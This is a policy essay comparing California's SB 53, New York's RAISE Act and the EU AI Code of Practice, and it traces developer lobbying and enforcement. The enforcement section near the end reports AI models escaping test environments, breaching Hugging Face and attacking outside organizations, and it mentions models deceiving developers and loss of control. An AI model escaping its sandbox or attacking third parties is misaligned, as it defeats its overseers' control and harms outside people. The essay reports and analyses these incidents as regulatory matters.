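OpenAI wrote to Newsom on August 11, before the Assembly narrowed the bill. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) didn't mention SB 53 by name. In it, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, asked California for what lawyers call deemed compliance. The state would consider developers compliant with its requirements "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code of Practice, or when they enter a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for national security risks.

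Lehane argued that the EU's Code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering, and that federal and European bodies could do safety reviews that a state couldn't, including tests that need sensitive national security information. He also warned that inconsistent rules would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored them. OpenAI's public summary (2025) repeated the company's 2024 warning about a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in the proposal, because it had announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to working with CAISI, so it would have met California's requirements more or less automatically.

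Suppose Larkspur signs the Code in March and breaks its own framework in June. If California had adopted Lehane's wording, Larkspur would have complied with state law by signing, and the attorney general couldn't have fined it for the breach. The European Commission might have acted under the AI Act, but California would have had no say in that. The public would also have seen less, because the Code, according to Transformer, obliges signatories to write safety frameworks but not to publish them in full.

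The federal route was even weaker. *The Safe Harbor Trap* pointed out that agreements with CAISI are voluntary arrangements for particular tests, that the results need not be public, and that California can't enforce them. The agreements also don't replace incident reports or whistleblower protections. Because Lehane asked for either route to be enough, a company could have chosen the federal agreement and ignored the Code.

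The essay distinguished harmonization, in which governments align their definitions and paperwork but each keeps its power to enforce, from substitution, in which a company that complies with one set of rules is exempt from the other. The essay seems right that OpenAI asked for substitution while calling its proposal harmonization, although California could have avoided the worst of the problem by requiring companies to sign up to the other rules and also follow them.

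Lehane is right about expertise, and even the essay conceded that California shouldn't test models against classified threats by itself. But SB 53 requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, which a state can handle. It doesn't require the state to test anything. The complaint about duplication is also weaker than it seems, because if the Code does require similar work, a developer can write one framework for Brussels and post a redacted version for California.

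Brundage wrote that OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal AI regulation, and he suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down." OpenAI later changed its position and in 2026 asked California to strengthen the law.

The final version of SB 53 contains a much narrower form of deemed compliance, which was not in the July text. It covers only incident reporting, and no European code qualifies. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard instead counts as compliant only to the extent that it meets that standard, and violates California's act if it falls short. This reverses OpenAI's proposal, because a developer that opts into voluntary federal guidance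 makes that guidance binding on itself.

Newsom wrote in his signing message that further action would be necessary to align the rules if Congress adopted standards that maintained or exceeded California's protections, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). OpenAI, which had not endorsed the bill, then said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government."

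### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the narrowed text came out. It still preferred federal regulation, but wrote that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington." It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts." Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told KQED that SB 1047 would have required companies to comply with precise tests that would quickly go out of date.

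That description of SB 1047 was harsh. The bill's June 2024 version required very detailed test plans, but neither that version nor the final one specified which tests companies had to run. The main thing SB 53 removed was the state's power to judge whether a company's methods were good enough.

Anthropic also argued that SB 53 would formalize what it and several rivals already did, and that without such a law, competition might give developers of increasingly powerful models growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. This is plausible, and it suits Anthropic, which would rather not be the only company bearing the cost of these programs. But SB 53 does less to prevent this than the argument suggests, because a developer under competitive pressure can still weaken its framework if it does so openly.

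Anthropic also named three things it wanted to improve:

- **The computing threshold.** It considered 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point, but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.
- **More detail.** Developers should have to say more about their tests, evaluations and safeguards.
- **Rules that can change.** Regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology develops.

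The Assembly had just moved the bill in the opposite direction on all of these. It had excluded models below the threshold, reduced the detail companies had to publish, and taken away the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope. Anthropic didn't ask for the audits to be restored. Its support for the bill despite the Assembly's changes suggests that it cared more about getting a basic disclosure law than about the improvements it wanted.

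### The other developers and the trade associations

Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July to ask for their views, and most industry executives stayed neutral in public, according to the newsletter Project Liberty. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are all absent from the Assembly committee's lists of registered supporters and opponents. Industry Insider counted Meta and OpenAI among the bill's most vocal opponents, but OpenAI's letter proposed an alternative route to compliance without openly opposing SB 53, and Meta called the law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* treated Meta's statement as support, which is generous because it came too late to help the bill pass.

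The industry had complaints about SB 53 despite its public neutrality. Transformer reported that opponents mostly took them to Wiener's office, arguing that the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws.

Trade associations objected openly. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose it unless the Legislature amended it further. In a joint letter that the Assembly committee quoted, they argued that the law should target risky models instead of large companies. Newsom's own working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models.

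This objection was good but awkward for the bill's opponents to make. The Assembly had just raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy them, which exempted more companies from the framework requirement.

The associations also asked the Legislature to make clear that a developer isn't responsible for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified. This was reasonable, since the act doesn't settle the matter. Their complaints about enforcement were less convincing. They called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive, but that is the maximum, and the amount depends on severity. They worried that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, but the report needs only a short statement, and the company can amend it later. They also wanted at least 60 days to correct violations without a penalty. This would do little harm when a form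 is late, but a developer that had released a model without its promised safeguards could have gone two months without facing a fine.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7 on September 12, and the Senate approved the amended version 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29. Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, warned that the law could squeeze out startups, entrench the biggest companies and encourage 50 different state regimes. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told Nolan that the concern about startups was "overblown," because a tiny startup can't pay for a training run large enough for the law to apply. A company that can pay for one but earns less than $500 million a year only has to publish the basic transparency report, report serious incidents,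 avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and respect its whistleblowers' rights.

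## How did New York's RAISE Act come to follow California's text?

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill required more of developers than SB 53 does, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to replace most of it with California's wording. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. Several trade associations and a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had campaigned against the bill.

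### The bill that passed in June

The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had spent a total of more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. It would therefore have covered a well-funded company with nothing to sell yet, and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* named Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's startup, as a likely example. The bill also covered some smaller models that these companies made by distillation, or training a small model to imitate a large one.

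Each company needed a safety framework describing "reasonable protections" that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also had to put appropriate safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It couldn't deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deployment included the company's own use of the model, except for purposes such as developing and testing it.

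Under this bill, the attorney general could have argued that the fictional Larkspur, with its honest but absurdly high threshold, lacked protections that appropriately reduced the risk. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Unlike the final SB 1047, the bill allowed these large fines even if no harm had occurred or was imminent. The ban didn't depend on a company's own tests finding an unreasonable risk, although Transformer described it that way, so Larkspur couldn't have escaped it by testing badly and finding nothing.

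Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, originally wanted outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, but earlier amendments had removed both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores's office believed that New York's labor law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

### What developers, investors and universities wanted

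Bores told Transformer that he had shown the leading AI companies two drafts before introducing the bill, and that some groups had engaged with the drafts in detail. By contrast, he said, Californian venture capital groups had declined to suggest edits and then spent money trying to defeat the bill.

Anthropic had no official position when the bill passed, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, but its co-founder Jack Clark criticized the bill on X. Clark thought the definition of a safety incident was so broad, and the 72-hour deadline so short, that companies would report too much and overlook the serious cases. He also wanted companies to have a chance to fix deficient plans before the state penalized them. He warned that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations were a real risk to smaller companies. Bores replied that courts usually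 reserve the largest fines for severe violations, and that financial firms already report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

Clark had a point about the definition, because one category of incident, a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user," could describe much of what AI agents ordinarily do. But the bill counted such an event only if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm," which would have excluded most trivial cases. His concern about smaller companies was weaker, because a company that has spent $100 million on training runs can afford legal advice.

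Google, Meta and Microsoft's aims in New York are less clear. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* cited a Financial Times report that lobbyists for all three were pushing in Washington for a moratorium on state AI legislation. A moratorium would have threatened the RAISE Act along with many other bills, so the companies' push for one is little evidence of which of the act's terms they disliked.

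Meta was also a member of the AI Alliance, an association of companies and academic institutions that promotes open-source AI. In a June 10 letter to legislative leaders, the AI Alliance (2025) argued that developers of downloadable models can't foresee or prevent every misuse, and that the bill would effectively ban large open-source models in New York. This objection had some force, since a developer can't monitor a model once strangers have copied it. However, the bill excluded harm caused by another person unless the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The AI Alliance called these concepts untested, but courts have long used foreseeability in negligence cases.

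The letter also repeated a complaint made in California that computing power is a poor measure of risk. The bill's rule on distilled models addressed a small part of that problem.

Universities took part in the campaign against the bill through their membership in the AI Alliance. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reported that the group had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 in a month on advertisements against the bill. The bill exempted universities' academic research, so they had little to fear from it directly, though they might have worried about losing access to open models. The group's advertisements are weak evidence of what any one member, whether a university or Meta, thought of the bill.

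Investors and trade associations were much more openly hostile to the bill. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and advertised against the bill, calling it a threat to startups and jobs. Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Hochul to veto it. In a joint letter reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, trade associations argued for enforcing existing laws against specific misuse instead of regulating the underlying models.

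### The chapter amendment

In California, the Assembly narrowed SB 53 before it passed. New York's governor can use a **chapter amendment** to change a bill after the legislature passes it. The governor negotiates changes with the sponsors and legislative leaders, signs the bill as passed, and relies on them to pass a second bill with those changes. The governor has plenty of time to negotiate. Andrews explains in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the period for signing starts only when the governor asks for the bill, and that a bill left unsigned at the end of the year dies.

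Hochul used almost all of the time she had to act on the bill. In December she proposed replacing the entire RAISE Act with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated this weaker version as her best offer, and MultiState reported that the alternative was a veto. The sponsors, Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, negotiated some of their provisions back in, and Hochul signed the original bill on December 19.

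Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that tech lobbyists had won changes by arguing that state laws should be uniform, so that companies know what to expect. Uniformity is a sensible reason for two states to use the same definitions and forms, but a weaker reason for New York to drop its additional requirements, because a company can comply with both laws by meeting the stricter one. However, California's SB 53 was already law, so if the two texts had to match, New York's would have to change.

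The sponsors introduced the amending bill on January 8, 2026. It passed the Senate 58 to 1 on January 28 and the Assembly on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). The original Act was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after she signed it. The strict version therefore appears to have been in force for about a week before the new text postponed the whole law to January 2027.

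| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Companies that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier training | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Distilled models | Included above $5 million in computing costs | No special rule |
| Models posing an unreasonable risk | Ban on deployment | No ban |
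| Content of the framework | Protections that would "appropriately reduce" risk | "In detail," how the company "handles" ten topics |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, for a narrower set of incidents |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main recipient of reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
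| Casualties in a catastrophe | At least 100 | More than 50 |

The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline after Hochul had offered California's 15 days. They also changed the wording of the framework duty. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Larkspur would have to describe more fully the afternoon its two employees spent testing the model, but it could still keep its threshold.

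The new office is a bigger gain. Fees on the large developers fund it, and it can make rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to lawmakers. The New York office probably couldn't tell Larkspur where to set its threshold, because the requirements it can add concern reporting and publication, but it could demand more information about how Larkspur chose that threshold.

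The deployment ban was the largest loss. Suppose Larkspur tests its model properly and concludes that it poses an unreasonable risk of mass death. The June bill would have barred Larkspur from releasing the model. Under the amended Act, Larkspur must publish a summary of that conclusion and can then release the model, unless its own framework forbids the release. Its managers might be reluctant to publish the summary, and it might lose customers, but the Act leaves the decision to release the model to the company.

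Switching to a revenue threshold also frees some companies from needing a framework. As in California, a company that has spent $400 million on training but earns almost nothing doesn't need one, and the Act sets no fine if that company fails to report an incident.

Some of the changes taken from California strengthened the bill. The new text lowered the casualty threshold and added California's confidential summaries of risk from internal use and its 30-day deadline for justifying changes to a framework.

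### Stolen model weights under the three texts

A thief copies the weights of Larkspur's newest model. Someone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards, and Larkspur knows that the model can then help make a pathogen. Nobody has been hurt yet.

| Text | Must Larkspur report the theft now? | Deadline when a report is due |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Very likely | 72 hours |
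| SB 53 | No | 15 days |
| RAISE Act as amended | No | 72 hours |

The original bill counted theft of model weights as a safety incident if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Larkspur's knowledge of what the model can do would probably have satisfied that condition. But if the thief had taken an encrypted copy with no way to open it, the company could reasonably have said that the risk hadn't increased. Larkspur might also have pointed to its very high threshold and denied that the model was dangerous, though a court could have rejected that argument.

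SB 53 requires a report only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury," and the amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, uses the same words. New York's 72 hours therefore begin only when Larkspur determines, or has good reason to believe, that the theft has led to death or injury. If somebody uses the stolen model in an attack a year later and investigators never trace it to the theft, the 72 hours may never begin.

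New York's 24-hour rule for imminent danger has the same limit as California's, so it doesn't close the gap. The 72-hour deadline is still worth having for the incidents the Act covers, but it doesn't ensure that the state is warned about stolen weights when a warning would be most useful.

Accounts of the law have blurred this point. The sponsors' press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), said developers must report whenever they reasonably believe "a safety incident" has occurred, using the broader term from the June bill. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, was written before the final text appeared and still listed unauthorized access and failures of control as reportable.

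The San Francisco Public Press (2026) correctly reported that the new definition had removed most early warnings, but it wrongly described the June bill's rule on stolen weights as unconditional. It also implied that the remaining duty required the company to predict the scale of a disaster. But the amended Act copies California's rule on models that deceive their developers, which applies before any harm occurs and doesn't require the company to forecast the number of deaths.

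Gounardes's office told the Public Press that he had written the original provision on stolen weights to close California's loophole. Gounardes said of Hochul's office, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that," and added that he might return to the issue.

### Strongest law or near copy?

After the signing, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told The New York Times that the company still preferred a single federal standard, but that New York and California together were "a big step in the right direction." This fits OpenAI's earlier complaints about a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic also expressed support and said that similar laws in two large state economies were good for policy. Much of what Clark had criticized in June was gone by then. The fines were 90% lower and the definition of an incident was narrower, though the 72-hour deadline remained.

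Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for New York's technology companies that had lobbied against the bill, also praised the alignment with California. In its statement, the group described the new law as a way to reduce the number of different rules companies face, and didn't mention safety.

Gounardes told City & State that he and his allies had "passed now the strongest law in the country." That claim was defensible in December 2025, when the only comparable law was California's SB 53. New York had the shorter deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and an office that could make rules. But New York's act lacked the whistleblower protections in California's, and in July 2026 Illinois went beyond both states by requiring independent audits.

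Critics called the amended Act a near copy. The Public Press calculated that the provisions New York took from California were about 95% identical to the original text. That figure is a little misleading, because a few words can change a law greatly, as the phrase "death or bodily injury" did. Still, the critics are closer to the truth about what developers must do, since neither state can punish a company for a weak framework that it honestly publishes and follows. The sponsors have a better case about what New York might do later, because the new office could try to make developers report stolen weights before anyone is hurt. A developer would probably argue that the legislature had deliberately left out that requirement.

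## What did developers seek in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI?

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 with binding duties for companies that develop the most capable models, so opponents of regulation could not hope to block a safety law there as they could in Sacramento and Albany. Developers instead lobbied over how much the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting those duties, would require of them. Google and Microsoft argued that assessing the risk of large-scale discrimination should be optional, and the next draft made it so. Technology industry bodies complained about compulsory outside evaluation, but the final text kept it, with exemptions.

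### Binding duties and a voluntary code

The Act calls companies that put models on the European market "providers" and calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk." It presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) quotes the four duties that Article 55 places on providers of these models. Providers must evaluate the models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art," assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the models and their hardware adequately secure.

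These duties would be a problem for the fictional Larkspur. California and New York can't fine it for setting an absurdly high threshold, as long as it publishes and follows its framework. In Europe, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could argue that an afternoon of testing by two employees doesn't reflect the state of the art. Larkspur couldn't escape the duty by refusing to sign the Code, because the duty comes from the Act.

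Signing mainly changes how a company proves that it complies. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are just as effective, which takes extensive effort, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), an opinion piece by a former Commission official and a researcher at the nonprofit The Future Society. The first two drafts stated that following the Code was not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so signing isn't a complete defense.

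A voluntary code looks like a failure if the largest companies don't sign it, so threatening not to sign gave them leverage. Nemitz and Oueslati thought some people in the EU had judged the Code's success by whether Big Tech signed, which let companies use the threat to weaken it. Meta announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, five months before the final text existed.

Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that the Commission could adopt the Code without the companies' signatures and make it the official way of assessing compliance. The threat not to sign therefore worked only to the extent that the Commission wanted the signatures more than it wanted a strict text.

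### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in September 2024. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and two people who also took part in the American debate: Rishi Bommasani, who is listed first on the California working group's report, and Markus Anderljung, who had led the 2023 paper that discussed licensing frontier models. The experts published drafts on November 14 and December 19, 2024, and March 11, 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They missed the Act's deadline of May 2, 2025, and the final text came out on July 10.

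About 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) reports 427 submissions to an initial consultation and 354 responses to a survey on the first draft. But model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with LobbyControl, found 15 American companies on the invitation list, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on politics, and their investigation relied partly on unnamed insiders.

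According to the investigation, some 350 other organizations had no access to these workshops and didn't receive the minutes. At the general meetings, they had to submit questions beforehand and could respond to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organization, said the organizers told the groups at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

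Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Both complaints could be fair, because the developers were a small minority but had unusually good access.

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had received special treatment and that everyone could take part "through the same channels." This is hard to reconcile with the second draft, which lists "Provider workshops" among the key features of the process. When the Commission announced the third draft, it offered dedicated workshops to model providers and said the chairs planned additional ones for civil society and for companies that build on the models.

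The Commission could have given a better defense by arguing that the drafters needed to know which tests were practical, and that the companies that run the tests were obvious people to ask. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati alleged that the Commission had shown the latest version of the text only to a few leading American companies, which would be harder to justify. By then the companies also had support from the US government, whose Mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code.

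### Which risks must a company assess?

Under the first draft, signatories would treat six things as systemic risks: offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over autonomous models, the use of models to automate AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies." The last two go well beyond anything in SB 53.

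According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the second draft divided risks into those every signatory had to assess and a weaker category of additional risks to consider. Discrimination was still in the compulsory group. Google and Microsoft then used identical wording in confidential papers to EU member states to argue that it should be optional. In the third draft, a company had to check for discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model.

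The investigation concluded that the two companies had coordinated and got the change they wanted. Their identical wording is good evidence that they coordinated, or at least copied from a common source such as a trade association. It is weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the chairs may have had their own reasons for making it. The published investigation includes no reply from Google or Microsoft.

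A decent argument for the change is that discrimination isn't peculiar to the most advanced systems. A small, cheap model that screens job applications can discriminate as badly as a frontier model, and other parts of the Act deal with high-risk uses. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) noted that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and that one of its recitals gives discrimination as an example. Van der Geest's more practical objection was that if companies have to check only for foreseeable discrimination, they will decide for themselves what is foreseeable.

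*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, also sought to remove manipulation from the list of risks that companies must assess. It argued that manipulation depends mostly on how a company deploys a model, and that the Act already bans manipulative techniques. The attempt failed, and the final chapter requires every signatory to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. The list no longer includes discrimination or the first draft's separate category for automated AI research.

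### When must outsiders test a model?

The first draft required signatories to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or a suitable third party. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* observed that the Act did not provide for such external audits. The companies' complaint that the Code went beyond the Act was therefore accurate on this point.

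The German lobby paper argued that outside assessment should be voluntary because the Act lets providers choose internal or external testing, the science of evaluation is immature, and few outsiders are qualified. It proposed that the Code encourage outside assessment only when the model poses additional risks compared with existing models, the company lacks the expertise to assess them itself, and it can find a qualified assessor. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reported that some technology industry bodies also criticized "burdensome" external assessments in the third draft.

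Assessors were scarce, but requiring outside assessments is one way to create demand for them. Outside assessors are also useful because even a company with excellent testers has a commercial interest in a reassuring result. The proposal assumed they are useful only when a company lacks expertise.

According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final text requires a signatory to use independent external evaluators unless it can't appoint a qualified one or can demonstrate that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code. These exemptions resemble two of the lobby paper's conditions. The Code omits the paper's other condition, so a company can't skip outside evaluation simply because it has good testers of its own.

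Larkspur would now need outsiders to test its model. It might claim that it couldn't find any, and whether the AI Office accepts that would depend largely on how hard it expects a company to look. The "similarly safe" exemption could also become important if developers release many models that each improve only slightly on the last.

### How exact should the commitments be?

The first two drafts relied on key performance indicators (KPIs) to show whether a company had done what it promised. The chairs described the intended structure as a series of if-then rules. If a model had capability X, the company would put safeguards Y in place, and indicators Z would track them. Under the first draft, companies would also estimate when they would develop models with dangerous capabilities, and would repeat their evaluations at least every six months after release.

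In a confidential paper, Meta criticized the second draft as "regulatory overreach" that threatened AI innovation in the EU, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. LexisNexis reported that the third draft removed the key performance indicators and gave providers more room to choose their methods. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs explained that they had focused on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text. They had already written in the second draft that the Code should recognize a less burdensome method if a company could show that it was at least as safe.

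The German lobby paper still found the third draft too prescriptive. Some of its objections were reasonable, such as the one to the idea that members of a company's evaluation team should have qualifications such as a PhD, because nobody had shown that such credentials improved the tests. Its objection to early risk assessments was less persuasive. The third draft required a company to send the AI Office its safety plans and its forecasts of a model's capabilities within four weeks of first notifying the office about the model. The paper objected that training would usually be unfinished by then, so the assessment would be incomplete. That is true, but a regulator that first sees a plan when the model goes on sale cannot question it during training.

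A nonprofit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry resisted copyright rules even more than outside evaluation. The code's third draft replaced several firm copyright duties with "reasonable efforts."

The final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets a moving standard instead of fixed indicators. Signatories will often have to use methods that match or exceed the state of the art, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. This gives developers flexibility but still constrains them, because the standard rises when other companies find better methods. The AI Office also has to establish what the state of the art is before it can criticize anyone for falling short.

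The more general the Code's wording is, the more someone has to explain later. One commitment requires companies to make clear who is responsible for managing systemic risk, give those people adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. Fifteen months after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyzed what this commitment means and offered companies a detailed checklist. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently.

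### Who signed, and on what terms

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. OpenAI soon cited the Code in California as a substitute for state requirements.

Anthropic supported the Code and said that the required safety frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy," which it had published in 2023. It stressed the need for flexibility, noting that it had revised its policy several times as it learned from using it. It also wanted organizations such as the Frontier Model Forum to establish common safety practices and evaluation standards that evolve with the technology. Anthropic called the Forum a third-party organization, although Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it. If the Forum decides what counts as good practice, the developers will be helping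 to define the state of the art that the Code expects of them.

Google, which had cast doubt on its participation earlier in the year, signed with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, and that requirements exposing trade secrets could be especially harmful. xAI signed only the safety chapter, although it has the most demanding requirements for frontier developers on catastrophic risk.

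Meta kept its promise not to sign the Code. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quoted Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, saying that the Code created legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act." He had a point about outside evaluators, but Meta must still assess and mitigate systemic risks from any model the Act covers, and by not signing it gave up the simplest way to show that it does so.

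### What Europe requires that California doesn't

The table compares SB 53 with the combination of the Act and the Code's safety chapter, because the Act provides the legal force and the chapter provides most of the detail.

| Subject | SB 53 | AI Act and safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Quality of testing | The company decides | Often at least the state of the art |
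| Outside evaluators | Describe the approach to using them | Required, with two exemptions |
| Manipulation | Not covered as such | Must be assessed |
| Responsibility within the company | Describe internal governance | Assign four defined roles and give them adequate resources |
| Public access | Redacted framework and summaries of assessments | No duty to publish the full framework |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

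The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

California is stricter than the Code about publication. The Code's first draft would have made signatories publish their frameworks and their safety reports on each model, with redactions, but the final version dropped the duty to publish full frameworks. Europe therefore relies more on its regulator to notice a weak framework. In California, journalists and rival companies have more to read, though the attorney general has less to enforce.

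### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The AI Office can now demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards, impose fines, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that its first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, and that it may use its formal powers when these are not enough. The AI Office has limited staff for technical work, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement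 starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

On August 24 the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, described the supervision before August as very cooperative.

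The AI Office faced a harder case after two incidents that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. The AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent both requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what each company had changed afterward.

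The incidents happened even though both companies had signed the Code, but that doesn't show whether they broke its terms. In an open letter that Uuk described, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to enforce the Act and the Code fully and to build the capacity to verify what companies report, because the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations.

As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and might begin in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

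A case could fail because the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures. If it does not, the AI Office would have its weakest powers over models that a company is still testing, even when those models attack somebody outside the company. SB 53, by contrast, explicitly covers internal use through the confidential summaries that large developers send to the state.

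## Why did some developers back stricter laws in 2026?

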